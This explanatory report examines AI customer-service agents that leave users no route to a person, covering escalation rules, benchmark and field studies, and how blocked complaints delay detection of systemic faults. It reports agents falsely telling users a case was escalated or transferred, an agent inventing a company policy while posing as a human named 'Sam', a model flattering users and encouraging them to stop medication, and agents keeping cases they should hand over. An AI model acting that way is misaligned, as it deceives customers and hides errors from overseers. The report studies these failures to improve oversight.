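# What oversight remains when users cannot get past an AI agent to a person

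## What a human fallback does

A human fallback is a way for the user of an automated service to get a person to look at the case and change the outcome. Pressing zero in a telephone menu is a familiar example. The White House's *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback*, part of a 2022 policy blueprint that the US government has since archived, said people should get "timely human consideration and remedy" when an automated system fails, makes an error or produces a result they want to contest. In 2022 the White House could still cite customer service as a good example, because chatbots answered common questions and staff handled complicated ones.

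Companies and public agencies now let software built on language models handle a customer's or claimant's whole case, and some leave no way to reach a person. This report calls such software an AI agent. It talks with the user and can also act on the case, for example by refusing a refund or closing an account. The operator is the company or public agency that runs the AI agent and is responsible for it. Escalation is the transfer of a case from the AI agent to a person, either because the user asks for it or because the agent decides to.

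Many people try to get transferred to a person. *AB 1609* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on customer service chatbots, cites an Ipsos survey in which 35% of respondents said chatbots solve their problems effectively and 85% said they usually need a human. The answers cover chatbots of every age and quality, so they are better evidence of demand for a person than of what a current AI agent can do, for which they are weak evidence.

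### A frozen account

In a hypothetical case, an upholsterer named Irene takes her customers' money through an account with a payment company. She moves to a bigger workshop and changes her address. Four days later, a hotel pays her a $9,000 deposit, several times her usual order. The company's AI agent treats a new address followed by a large payment as a sign that a thief has taken over the account, so it freezes the money.

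Irene, whose rent is due on Friday, opens the chat window and gets the same AI agent. She uploads the hotel's order and the lease on the workshop. The agent replies that the review is complete and the account will stay frozen. She asks for a person, and it says it cannot transfer her.

In The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026), Jasmine Ault, a Toronto woman, describes losing a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts without warning. Five days later, she had reached only Meta's AI chatbots, which could not resolve the matter, and had no person to ask whether Meta had grounds to close the accounts. The story gives only her side because Meta had not yet replied to the news agency, so whether it had such grounds remains unknown.

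### Answering and acting

The California committee sorts chatbots by whether they follow a menu, match keywords to stored answers, or, like the newest ones, generate language. What the software can do besides reply matters more for oversight. A chatbot that only answers questions can mislead a customer, sometimes expensively, but a staff member still has to issue the refund or close the account. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) covers more autonomous agents, which take consequential actions through backend tools that connect them to the operator's records and systems.

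When the agent both decides and acts, the employee a customer reaches through the fallback may be the first person to look at the case. In Irene's case, the software that froze the account also reviews her objection to the freeze, and if it misread the new address the first time, it will probably misread it again. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a checker that uses the same model, context and evidence as the actor can share its blind spots. They add that an action can harm someone who didn't ask for it, as when a booking agent cancels another passenger's travel.

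Shi and DiFranzo also examined 63 public documents about such systems, mostly research papers, to see which functions a reader could reconstruct. The tools an agent acts through were clear in 40 documents, and escalation was clear in 7. Contestability, an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered, was clear in only 1, a general design paper with no running agent. A single coder did most of the work, and the sample was hand-picked. Operators may also have controls that they do not publish, so the counts describe only what developers write about. An outsider who wants to know whether Irene's payment company has a working appeal would still get little help from such documents.

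### Three jobs

The most obvious job of a human fallback is to correct an error in one person's case. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article on why regulators put people into automated decisions, distinguishes two kinds of error. In the first, the system gets the facts wrong, as with Irene, whose account no thief has touched. In the second, a result that is right for most people is wrong for this one. The article's example is software that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. A person who learns the missing fact can adjust the result. In Irene's case, an employee at the payment company could telephone the hotel to check.

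A human fallback also alerts the operator to systemic errors, which are faults that produce the same kind of wrong outcome in many cases. Irene ran into one, because the agent will freeze the account of anyone who moves premises and then has a good week. An employee who unfreezes a florist's account on Monday and a dentist's on Wednesday may notice that both had just moved. Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine roles for a human in the loop and say the list is incomplete. It has no separate entry for detecting systemic errors, and the closest role is correcting bias. The omission is understandable, because these errors come to light as a by-product of handling complaints. For the same reason, an operator can easily overlook this benefit when calculating how much it would save by removing the staff.

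The third job of a human fallback is to make a person answerable. Shi and DiFranzo, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, treat accountability as a procedure in which an actor must answer to a forum that can question it, judge it and require a correction. A log of the agent's actions may be evidence in that procedure but cannot replace it. If Irene reaches an employee with authority over her account, that employee must explain the freeze or lift it.

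Bearing responsibility is the easiest of the three jobs to fake. Crootof, Kaminski and Price accept that a person can fairly bear responsibility if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. An employee who lacks these becomes what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a system they could not influence, while the people who designed or bought the system avoid it.

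An operator can do one of a human fallback's jobs, such as correcting an individual error, and neglect the others. The consumer advocate Christopher Elliott (2026), in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, describes the case of Amy Pollick, who lost $125 when hackers emptied her PayPal account. An automated assistant offered to connect her to a person, but when she typed "Yes", it repeated the offer, four times in all. She wrote to the company's executive office and got no reply. When Elliott intervened, PayPal telephoned her, apologised and returned the money. The refund resolved Pollick's case, but it does not show whether anybody at PayPal repaired the loop.

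Operators have good reason to limit access to a person. AI agents handle routine requests quickly and at any hour, as Elliott concedes, and most contacts are routine. McConnell, in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, puts the number of accounts Meta disables each year in the billions, many of them for legitimate reasons. No operator could hire enough people to discuss each one. But if even one closure in a thousand were wrong, a billion closures would include a million mistakes. The White House proposed scaling human fallback to the stakes, with more staff and closer oversight where a system has more power over people's rights, opportunities or access to services. By that standard, someone whose business account is frozen has a stronger claim to speak to a person than someone who has forgotten a password.

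### The chain from error to repair

Before an operator can fix a systemic error, somebody has to notice and report it, and the operator has to receive the report and recognise it as part of a pattern. If any step fails, the ones after it don't happen.

Removing the human fallback has little effect on how often the agent makes errors or whether users notice the obvious ones. Irene still notices hers within the hour because she cannot pay her landlord. Less visible errors become harder to notice. If the agent wrongly refuses a customer a refund, she may assume the refusal is correct, and talking to a knowledgeable employee is one of the few ways she might learn otherwise.

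Without a human fallback, customers can still report problems, but a person may never receive their reports. Irene can type her complaint into the chat window as often as she likes, though some customers will stop after the second try. The complaint is stored in a transcript on the operator's computers, but nobody at the company knows about it unless somebody reads it or software picks it out for somebody to read.

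The agent can also hide from the user that a request has not reached a person. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a test in which a customer demands a full refund after an outage, although the contract doesn't provide for one. In one of the wrong replies, the agent claims to have passed the request to someone, though it has no way to do so. In another test, the user asks the agent to escalate a ticket and the system blocks every step. The wrong response there is to report that the ticket was escalated. These are constructed tests, so they don't show how often this happens in live services. The failure is harmful because a customer who believes that a person has her case will wait instead of trying elsewhere.

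When a report doesn't get through official channels, users can sometimes reach a person through private contacts. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a ruling by the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, concerns an Instagram account that posted images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta had failed to act, and it identified the two threats only after she complained to employees she happened to know.

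Without receipt, recognition fails as well, because the same person must see several reports to notice a pattern. An operator can partly make up for this by checking cases on its own initiative. Repair requires both preventing the error from recurring and undoing the harm it has already caused, and the operator may manage only one. Changing the address rule protects the next customer but does nothing about Irene's $9,000. The White House asked for both, saying that staff should enter the new decision throughout the system, undo the consequences of the old one, and put safeguards in place against the same error.

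### Four situations that look alike

"I couldn't get through to anyone" can describe four different situations, and they do different damage.

In the simplest situation, there is no person to take the case, so none of the human fallback's three jobs gets done. The White House cites a large corporation whose automated system fired workers with no possibility of human review or appeal.

In other services a person exists but the user cannot find them. China Daily says the option to switch to a person is often hard to find or buried behind several prompts, and reports that Chinese consumers filed 6,969 complaints about automated after-sales service in e-commerce in 2024, up 56.3% in a year. Users can seldom tell whether the person is hidden or doesn't exist, but outsiders sometimes can. CTV News' *Meta accounts being disabled for unclear reasons* recounts two cases in which Meta restored an account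 only after the BBC had asked its press office about it. So Meta had people who could reverse a closure, and a reporter could reach them when the account holder could not. An operator in this position corrects errors for customers who are persistent or well connected, and learns about its faults from an unrepresentative sample of its customers.

A third possibility is that a person answers but cannot change the outcome. The Oversight Board received more than 750 eligible comments on its case, largely from users who did not understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Some had opened a new account just to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes round-the-clock support, and still got no meaningful help. People with a grievance are the most likely to comment, so the figure doesn't measure how often this happens. The White House describes a more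 serious case, in which hospital software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's. She went without pain relief even after she had tracked down the mistake, because the doctors were afraid to override the system. An employee who cannot change the outcome for the user can still write the complaint down, so the second job can still be done.

Finally, a person with full authority may act too late. The White House classed systems that can withhold wages or cause immediate financial penalties as time-critical, and wanted human help to be immediately available for them. If an employee unfreezes Irene's account after three weeks, she will already have missed her rent, even though the records will show that the error was corrected.

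Delay may also make the person less effective. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. When staff took over chats that had gone beyond the AI agent's abilities, customer ratings and repeat contacts were statistically indistinguishable from those of chats that people handled throughout, though the work took longer. When staff took over because monitoring software had detected frustration or scepticism, they were much less able to restore service quality. Those chats may have been harder to begin with, so delay may not explain the whole gap.

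### What is left, and why leaving is a weak check

When a user cannot get past the AI agent, four other checks may still operate:

- legal rights, among them the European right to human intervention in some automated decisions
- the operator's own monitoring
- outside routes, meaning ways to challenge a decision that do not depend on the operator, such as a regulator, ombudsman, court or bank
- leaving for a competitor

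Leaving is the only form of oversight that needs no institution. If enough customers follow Irene to another payment company, the lost revenue gives the operator a reason to look for the fault. But high fees or an ugly app could also drive customers away, so the operator can't identify the fault from a falling customer count alone, whereas it could trace one complaint with a lease attached to the address rule. Leaving also comes after the harm, and Irene cannot take the frozen deposit with her. Some customers cannot even leave completely. One of Elliott's readers tried repeatedly to close a payment account, failed, and settled for emptying it and cutting every connection.

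People who get poor service from a government agency cannot switch to a competitor, as bank customers can. AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* describes the US Social Security Administration's move to have a chatbot answer phone calls first. Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in Alaska, needed to give the agency new bank details. She called her local office and the national helpline repeatedly without reaching a live representative. She asked for a callback that, she says, never came, and the website locked her out because it did not recognise her middle initial. Not all of these problems came from a chatbot.

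Users who leave a dominant platform for a rival lose their connections to the people who stay. CTV News reported on Felicia Chalikias, who called her Instagram page "basically the storefront" of her spray tanning business. When Meta disabled the account, her clients were still on Instagram. Ault could not let her contacts know that she had not blocked them. A rival may not behave better, either. McConnell, who sits on the Oversight Board, sees the same problems at many, if not all, of the major platforms. Starting again on the same platform can also fail. Some users who wrote to the Board had opened second accounts, which Meta disabled under its rule against opening a new account after a ban.

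## How an AI agent hands a case to a person, and why it may not

An escalation works only if something triggers it, the agent transfers the case, a record of the case goes with it, and an employee picks it up from a queue. The payment company's agent could not transfer Irene at all. Other agents can transfer users, but only under certain conditions, most of which the operator sets.

### When the user asks

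The simplest trigger for a handoff is a request from the user. Guests and hosts can ask Airbnb's support assistant for a person at any point in the conversation, according to *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a team at the company.

Other rules make the customer ask repeatedly. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built a simulated bank for *τ-Knowledge*, a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) for customer service agents. When a customer asks for a person about a problem the agent can handle, the agent must first tell her that it can help, and it may transfer her only once she has asked four times. The retail policy in *TRACER* (2026), a paper on how agents find the right tool, is stricter and allows a transfer only when the request is outside the agent's powers, however often the user asks. Both are test policies, so they don't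 show how often live services apply such rules.

An agent may have good reason to make the user wait for a person. In a telecoms example in *XYEval* (2026), a customer whose picture messages won't send demands a person. The agent first checks the remaining settings, since any of them might be causing the problem. It finds nothing wrong with them and then transfers the customer.

A rule like the retail policy assumes that an agent can do well whatever it is permitted to do. Irene's agent is permitted to review a freeze, so under that policy it should not transfer her to a person, however poor its review. In the simulated bank, the best model completed about a quarter of the tasks, and when the researchers supplied the necessary documents, the best result was just under 40%. Stronger models have since come out, but the policy would restrict transfers just as much with a weak agent as with a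 strong one.

*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer service design in which asking once for a person isn't enough to get a transfer. The software counts these requests and applies fixed rules to determine whether a transfer is appropriate. If the software classifies the conversation as having moved to a new subject, the count resets and the user may have to start asking again.

### When the agent is unsure

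An agent can also escalate because its confidence in its answer is low. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out when it should. Let p be the agent's probability of being right, w the cost of a wrong action and l the cost of a person's time. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × w, while escalating costs l, so the agent should escalate whenever p is below 1 − l/w. If a review costs $10 and a wrongful freeze costs $40, the agent should escalate whenever p is below 75%.

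The answer depends heavily on whose losses w includes. Suppose a wrongful freeze costs Irene $400 in late fees and missed work but costs the payment company only $12.50 in lost business. If w includes her loss, the agent should escalate unless it is 97.5% sure the freeze is right. If w includes only the company's loss, the agent can act when it is 20% sure, so it could follow the formula perfectly and still hand over almost no cases.

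AI models differ in how accurate their predictions must be before they act on them instead of handing the case to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models prediction tasks, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, told them how accurate such predictions tend to be, and asked whether to act or escalate. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so when it was about 91%. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted this threshold, so an operator that swaps one model for another may unintentionally change how many customers reach a person. The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the comparisons.

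Some of this can be fixed. When the researchers stated the costs and let GPT-5-mini reason for longer, its share of correct escalation decisions rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. A small model they trained on worked examples of the calculation got almost every decision right. When that model wasn't given an accuracy figure, though, it made one up, and its share of correct decisions fell to about 84%. An agent looking at Irene's account is unlikely to have an accuracy figure.

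Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the same ability in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, using 400 invented cases such as calls to a nurse line. The agent could answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate. Five small open models missed between 32% and 97% of the required escalations, although they had been told that a missed escalation did more harm than an unnecessary one. The models' average stated confidence ranged from 83% to 95% and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. Llama-3.2-3B asked another question in 70% of the cases it should have escalated. These models are far smaller than the best commercial ones, and a single author decided which cases required escalation, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a leading model would perform. The results do show that an agent's stated confidence can be a poor trigger for escalation.

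### Sixty fraud cases

Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, gave an agent the option to ask for help and recorded whether it did. A conventional classifier first scored synthetic mobile money transfers for the likelihood of fraud. The agent, built on Llama 3.3 70B, then investigated 60 cases with scores between 0.2 and 0.8, where the classifier was least sure. Half of them were fraudulent. The agent could look up the transfer, its score and the main reasons for that score, other transfers involving the same accounts, and similar past cases. It then had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate".

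The agent never chose to escalate a case to a person. It got 39 of the 60 cases right (65%), whereas treating every classifier score of 0.5 or more as fraud would have got 43 right. The agent disagreed with the classifier in eight cases, and in six of them it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, often with a coherent written explanation.

Sharma then wrote a rule to make the hand-overs that the agent had not made. A case would go to a person if the agent disagreed with the classifier and the classifier's score was at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule selected two cases, and the agent was wrong in both. But the agent was also wrong in 19 of the 58 cases left with it (67.2% accuracy), so the rule caught only 2 of its 21 errors.

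A broader rule that sent all eight disagreements to a person would have shown that person six errors. The counts imply that the agent and the classifier made the same mistake in the other 15, so no rule based on disagreement between them could catch those.

The 67.2% figure does not estimate how a working system would perform, because the sample is small, far fewer than half of the doubtful cases in live payments are fraudulent, and Sharma wrote the rule after seeing the cases. The study is still a warning against relying on an agent to decide when it needs help. The agent was allowed to ask but never did, and its explanations did not help identify which of its answers were wrong. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which withholds information that agents need and measures whether they ask for it, found no model with good judgment about when to ask. An agent that has mistaken Irene's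 move for a theft would not ask a person for help, because it would not be in doubt.

### Fixed rules and signs of distress

An operator can take the decision to escalate away from the agent. Airbnb sends identity checks and other safety-sensitive matters to a person regardless of the model's output. Zheng and colleagues added rules that looked for particular phrases, such as descriptions of dangerous symptoms. The share of missed escalations fell to between 12% and 24%, but unnecessary escalations increased. Such rules can miss the same symptom described in other words. For example, a rule that looks for "chest pain" would miss a caller who says it feels like an elephant is sitting on her. When the researchers reworded their phrases, detection fell from 100% to zero.

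An agent may also break a rule that plainly applies. In an airline example from *CompliBench* (2026), a traveller reports a damaged wheelchair and wants to file a claim. The guideline requires the agent to transfer the traveller to a human agent or a claims workflow, but the agent records the whole claim itself. A second AI model, checking for violations, approves this on the grounds that the agent has started a claims workflow.

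Signs of distress from a customer can also trigger a handoff. In the Alibaba experiment that *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reports, monitoring software detected such signs in 954 of the 11,069 chats that the AI agent handled, mostly in the later stages, and called in an employee. These chats took 40.8% longer than similar chats that people handled from the start, and customers were 6 percentage points more likely to come back with the same problem within a week. Ratings were 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale. The employees who took over also sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution.

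Employees did better when they stepped in on their own judgment, before the software reacted. Ratings in those chats were still 0.52 points lower than in comparable human-handled ones, and repeat contacts fell slightly, though the evidence for this is weak. Software that waits for signs of distress may also fail to call anyone when a customer like Irene stays calm and polite.

### The transfer, the record and the queue

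To transfer a case to a person, an AI agent has to call a backend tool, but it can announce a transfer without making that call. The grading rules in *MemComposer* (2026), a paper on agents' memory, treat this as a fake transfer and a critical error. Zhao and colleagues warn that a model that both makes the decisions and writes the reply can tell a user that "an agent can help" without routing the user anywhere.

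In Airbnb's redesigned assistant, one model decides whether to escalate and another, which cannot start a transfer, writes the reply. Each escalation has a reason code. Airbnb tested this on about 1,350 users and kept a similar number on the old system. Replies that offered to connect the user to a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, while actual hand-overs fell only from 8.56% to 8.20%. Most of the offers that disappeared had apparently not led to a person.

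The employee who receives the case needs to know what happened before the hand-over. Shi and DiFranzo argue that a hand-over is meaningful only if it is clear what triggers it, who receives it, what evidence goes with it and whether it stops the agent's action. They also warn that an employee who sees only the agent's own summary may miss what the agent missed. In one of Sharma's cases, the agent called the classifier's score of 0.677 the strongest evidence but cleared a fraudulent transaction because it was closer to a legitimate past case than to a fraudulent one. A reviewer with the full record can see that the agent's decision rested on this one comparison. Irene's reviewer would need the lease and the hotel's order, because the pattern the software flagged, "new address, then a large payment", looks just as suspicious to a person.

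A short record can also leave out what the agent tried and why it failed. When Airbnb's engineers passed only the cited sources from one model to the other, the reason an action was unavailable got lost. An employee who received a record with the same gap would have to ask the customer to start again.

Public documents rarely describe what happens after the hand-over. Of the 63 that Shi and DiFranzo examined, 43 described escalation only in part. Only 2 clearly described recovery, meaning a way to undo or remedy what the agent did. Shi and DiFranzo did not count retrying the same task as recovery, because a second attempt does not restore a cancelled booking.

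The case then waits in a queue. The length of the queue depends on how many people the operator employs behind the agent, and some consumer rules limit how long a customer may wait for a person. How staff are paid can also affect the help a customer gets. Alibaba paid its staff only by volume for the type of chat that the agent could handle, but by volume and quality for other chats, so they had less reason to spend extra time on an angry customer whom the software had passed to them.

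### What incident records and benchmarks show

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, 2026) searched two public databases of AI incidents for failures between people and agents. From 3,754 entries, they checked 950 candidates against news reports and other sources and kept 695. Two of the researchers described what had gone wrong in a sample of 200, and the team grouped the descriptions into 12 kinds of failure, revising the definitions over more than sixteen rounds. An incident could belong to several kinds.

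One kind is "intervention or handoff failure", in which someone recognises a problem, but trying to stop the agent or transfer the case to a person does not restore human control. Wang and colleagues found it in 42 incidents, or 6%. In 25 of these the user was involved at every step, and in 17 the agent worked largely on its own. Their examples are mostly failed attempts to stop an agent, such as an Australian telecoms company's bot that kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to halt it. The 42 incidents are therefore not a count of customers who asked for a person and did not get one. Such customers rarely make the news, and Wang and colleagues caution that their counts cover what became public and do not show how common each failure is.

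Another of their incidents suggests that some users never ask for a person because they think they are already talking to one. The support agent of Cursor, which makes a coding tool, signed its replies "Sam" and explained a login fault by citing a company policy that did not exist. Customers took the explanation for an official statement from a company representative.

Benchmarks could measure missed transfers directly, but an overall score can hide them. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) of Dialpad, a business communications company, tested 17 models on 500 scenarios based on real support calls. To pass, an agent had to solve the problem or transfer the customer appropriately, while also following the procedure and inventing nothing. The pass rate therefore does not separate missed transfers from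 other mistakes. The best model, GPT-5.4, passed 45% of the time on average, though its pass rate ranged from 34% to 59% depending on which of five AI judges graded it.

*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports better results for an agent with a narrower job, which was to question customers and route them to the right place. More than 90% of its hand-overs were warranted, and it made more than 90% of the hand-overs it should have made. Operators can evidently get an agent to pass on most of the cases it should if they design it to do so.

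Grading can discourage agents from transferring cases to a person. *MM-tau-p²* (2026) reports tests in which an agent correctly worked out that a customer's SIM card was locked, a problem it could not fix, and transferred the customer to a person. The AI judges sometimes marked this as a success and sometimes as a failure, in some cases only because the agent had made a transfer. A developer who tunes an agent to such scores will teach it to keep cases it cannot solve.

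### What the operator gains

Automation saved time at Alibaba, where the AI agent finished 35% of its chats without escalation. Those chats were 64.6% shorter than similar ones that people handled, and customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, although they rated the service 0.86 points lower. Customers whose problems the agent could not take on also benefited a little, because staff who supervised the agent had more attention to spare for the chats they handled themselves. Ratings for those chats rose by 0.09 points.

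Airbnb's assistant handles millions of conversations a month in 11 languages, and half of its replies arrive within five seconds. Zhao and colleagues estimate that running its own models costs Airbnb less than a tenth of what using an outside supplier's would. The estimate covers only computing costs, not any savings on staff.

Every transfer takes up an employee's time, so an operator has good reason to track the containment rate, the share of contacts that end without a transfer to a person. A high rate can mean the agent solves most problems, but a customer who gives up also counts as a success.

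An AI agent's containment rate can hide how many customers gave up. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) had several models handle complaints from simulated customers, who either accepted a resolution or gave up. In the retail complaints, 2.7% of customers gave up with GPT-5 and 41.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of these conversations ended in a transfer, so both models would have had a containment rate of 100%. Neither model is new, and real customers may be more or less patient than simulated ones.

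An operator can even save money when customers give up on refunds. Customers are more likely to give up if they are impatient or the amount is small, whether or not their claim is justified. Someone who is owed $30 may stop after twenty minutes, while Irene will keep trying for her $9,000. This can happen without the operator intending it. If the operator rewards managers for a higher containment rate, they can raise it by improving the agent or by making a person harder to reach, and the rate looks the same either way.

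Some operators use other measures alongside it. Airbnb monitors whether its agent escalates too little in each risk category and language, and follows up on conversations its systems flag. Alibaba counts customers who return with the same problem within seven days. Customers who have given up do not return, so on this measure too they look the same as customers whose problem the agent solved.

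## How complaints reveal faults in a system

Customers who give up also take away what they could have told the operator about a fault. How much the operator learns from the rest depends on how many complaints it receives, which is the product of five terms:

expected complaints received = decisions × error rate × share who notice × share who try to report × share who get through

Here, a complaint "gets through" when a person at the operator reads it. The terms multiply, so if any one of them is very small, almost no complaints get through.

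In an invented example, the AI agent at Irene's payment company makes 100,000 decisions a month, and a new fault makes 2% of them wrong. Of the 2,000 customers affected, 30% notice (600 people), and 40% of those try to report the error (240). The company receives 216 complaints a month if 90% of them get through to a person, and 12 if 5% do.

Customers also complain about things that have nothing to do with the fault, such as fees. Suppose they attempt 400 of these complaints a month and 90% get through, so the company receives 360. Then the company closes its human fallback, the share getting through drops to 5%, and the fault appears in the same month. Customers now attempt 640 complaints, but only 32 arrive. The number received has fallen by 91% even though the service got worse, and a manager who sees only that number could think the service had improved.

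### How long a fault stays hidden

Complaint numbers go up and down by chance, so a slight rise doesn't show that anything is broken. If complaints arrive independently, their number typically differs from its average by about the square root of that average, which is the standard deviation. Requiring an excess of five standard deviations is a strict test, because chance alone would almost never produce one.

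Let g be the share of complaints that get through and t the number of months since the fault began. The company will have received about 400gt unrelated complaints and 240gt about the fault. The excess reaches five standard deviations when 240gt = 5√(400gt), or when gt is about 0.174, so the wait is about 0.174/g months.

| | 90% get through | 5% get through |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about the fault, per month | 216 | 12 |
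| Unrelated complaints, per month | 360 | 20 |
| Time until the signal is clear | about 6 days | about 3.5 months |
| Wrong decisions by then | about 390 | about 6,900 |

To detect the fault, the company needs roughly 111 complaints, 42 of them caused by the fault, whatever share of complaints gets through. If that share is 18 times smaller, collecting them takes 18 times as long.

The calculation assumes the company knows how many complaints to expect in a normal month. Once the company closes the human fallback, the old figure of 360 no longer applies, and it has to work out a new one while the fault is already present. The real delay could therefore be longer than 3.5 months.

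A fault stays hidden even longer when few customers notice it. Blocking complaints also reduces the number of unrelated ones, which partly makes up for the lost complaints about the fault. When fewer customers notice the fault, only the complaints about it become rarer, and the time needed to detect it grows with the square of the reduction. If half as many customers notice, the wait at 5% rises from 3.5 months to about 14.

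Sorting complaints by subject can greatly shorten a company's wait. If only one in ten of the unrelated complaints concerns a frozen account, counting frozen-account complaints separately can cut the wait to about a tenth, or roughly 11 days at 5%, though the square-root rule is crude for such small numbers. Software that picks complaints out of the chat transcripts for an employee would also help by raising the share that gets through, but it would not give Irene anyone to talk to.

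### Testing reports as they arrive

A company that has to wait for evidence will want to check it every day. But an ordinary test with a 5% risk of a false alarm runs that risk again at each check, so an analyst who repeats it daily will sooner or later find a fault that isn't there. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, describe tests that an analyst can safely check after every report.

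Their tests compare a group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users. If people who recently moved make up 10% of the payment company's customers but file half of the complaints, the agent may be treating them worse than others. The analyst decides in advance how large a group's share of complaints must be to matter, for example twice its share of customers.

One of the tests works like a series of bets. The analyst starts with a stake of 1 and bets that each new report will come from a customer who has moved. For example, each report from such a customer might multiply the stake by 1.4, and every other report might multiply it by 0.9. If movers file exactly 20% of the reports, the stake stays level on average, because 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. Under a theorem called Ville's inequality, a stake that doesn't grow on average has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10.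 An analyst who raises the alarm at 10 therefore has at most a 10% risk of a false alarm, however often they check. If movers file half of the reports, the stake reaches 10 after about 20 reports. In the published version, the size of the bet adapts to the reports so far.

An analyst who doesn't know which group to suspect can test each one separately and raise the threshold. With 29 groups, the stake has to reach 290 instead of 10. Because the stake grows by multiplication, reaching 290 takes about 50 reports in the example, not 29 times as many as reaching 10. Somebody still has to list the groups beforehand. If nobody at the payment company thinks of recent movers as a group, the tests won't find them.

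A group may also file more reports because its members complain more readily. An analyst can't tell this from the reports alone, so has to assume a limit on this difference. Suppose no group files more than 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average. A group that files 1.75 times as many reports per person as the average must then suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often as average (1.75 ÷ 1.25).

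The way an AI agent blocks complaints can break that assumption. If it blocks the same share of complaints from every group, each group's share of the reports stays the same and the test only takes longer. But if customers who write fluent English get past the agent more easily, their complaints will make up more of the reports. The test may then flag these customers and miss a group that the agent harms more.

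### Vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues ran their tests on a real case in which reports had contained a warning. Some young men developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after a COVID-19 vaccine. Patients, health professionals and manufacturers reported cases to the US government's vaccine database. The researchers fed these reports into their tests in the order they had arrived and compared 29 groups defined by age and sex.

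With the threshold set at twice a group's share of vaccinations, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports, around the time the US authorised a vaccine for children aged 12 to 15. Across all the tests and settings, it took 34 to 111 reports to flag the young men. The published studies that identified young men as the group most affected came later and used more data.

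This is good evidence that reports can reveal a real danger early, but the researchers who ran the replay already knew to look for myocarditis rather than any other side effect. In 2021, that suspicion first came from individual doctors' case reports. The speed of the alarm also depended on the order of the reports. When the researchers shuffled them 100 times, the betting test raised an alarm within 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles, and the most cautious test did so in only about 20.

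Mortgages were a harder case. Journalists at The Markup found racial disparities in US loan approvals in 2019, even among applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues used data on about 183,000 applicants to three large lenders to simulate complaints from people whose applications had failed. They were looking for groups whose members often failed to get a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. There were 115 groups, many of them small.

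When applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to complain, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of 638 reports. The groups it flagged received unwarranted refusals about 70% more often than average. When the threshold was raised to 1.8 times a group's share of applicants, the test needed about 16,000 reports. The most cautious test never raised an alarm at that threshold in 100 runs of 40,000 reports each.

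The fastest test had a different flaw. In one setting, where the applicants in the worst financial health complained most, it raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged were only 5% more likely than average to be wrongly refused. Speed alone is therefore a poor measure of such a test.

An operator that receives 216 reports a month collects 638 in about three months. If a blocked complaint channel reduces that to 12 a month, collecting 638 takes more than four years, and by then the operator will probably have replaced the agent several times.

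### Turning reports into repairs

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose a permanent system in which people report specific experiences with a particular AI system, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns in them lead to action. They knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

Users can expose a fault by complaining in public. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not caught the problem before release. Users posted examples online, and about a week later the company withdrew the update.

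Public complaint worked here partly because the fault affected users of every sort, anyone could reproduce it, and the results were often funny or outrageous enough to share. A fault that freezes the accounts of people who have just moved has none of these features. Irene could post about her $9,000, but few strangers would have had the same experience, and most readers couldn't tell whether the company had good reason to freeze the money.

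A company can also answer every complaint and still miss a pattern. Dai and colleagues contrast two US systems. Officials search the vaccine database for unusual numbers of similar reports, while the consumer finance regulator passes each complaint to the company concerned for a reply. A support desk can miss a pattern in the same way if it unfreezes forty accounts one at a time and closes forty tickets. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, calls such repeats "variants". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines a variant as an incident that has the same causes as a known one, produces similar harms and involves the same system. If the payment company filed the florist's and the dentist's freezes as variants of Irene's, an employee could see at once how often the address rule had gone wrong.

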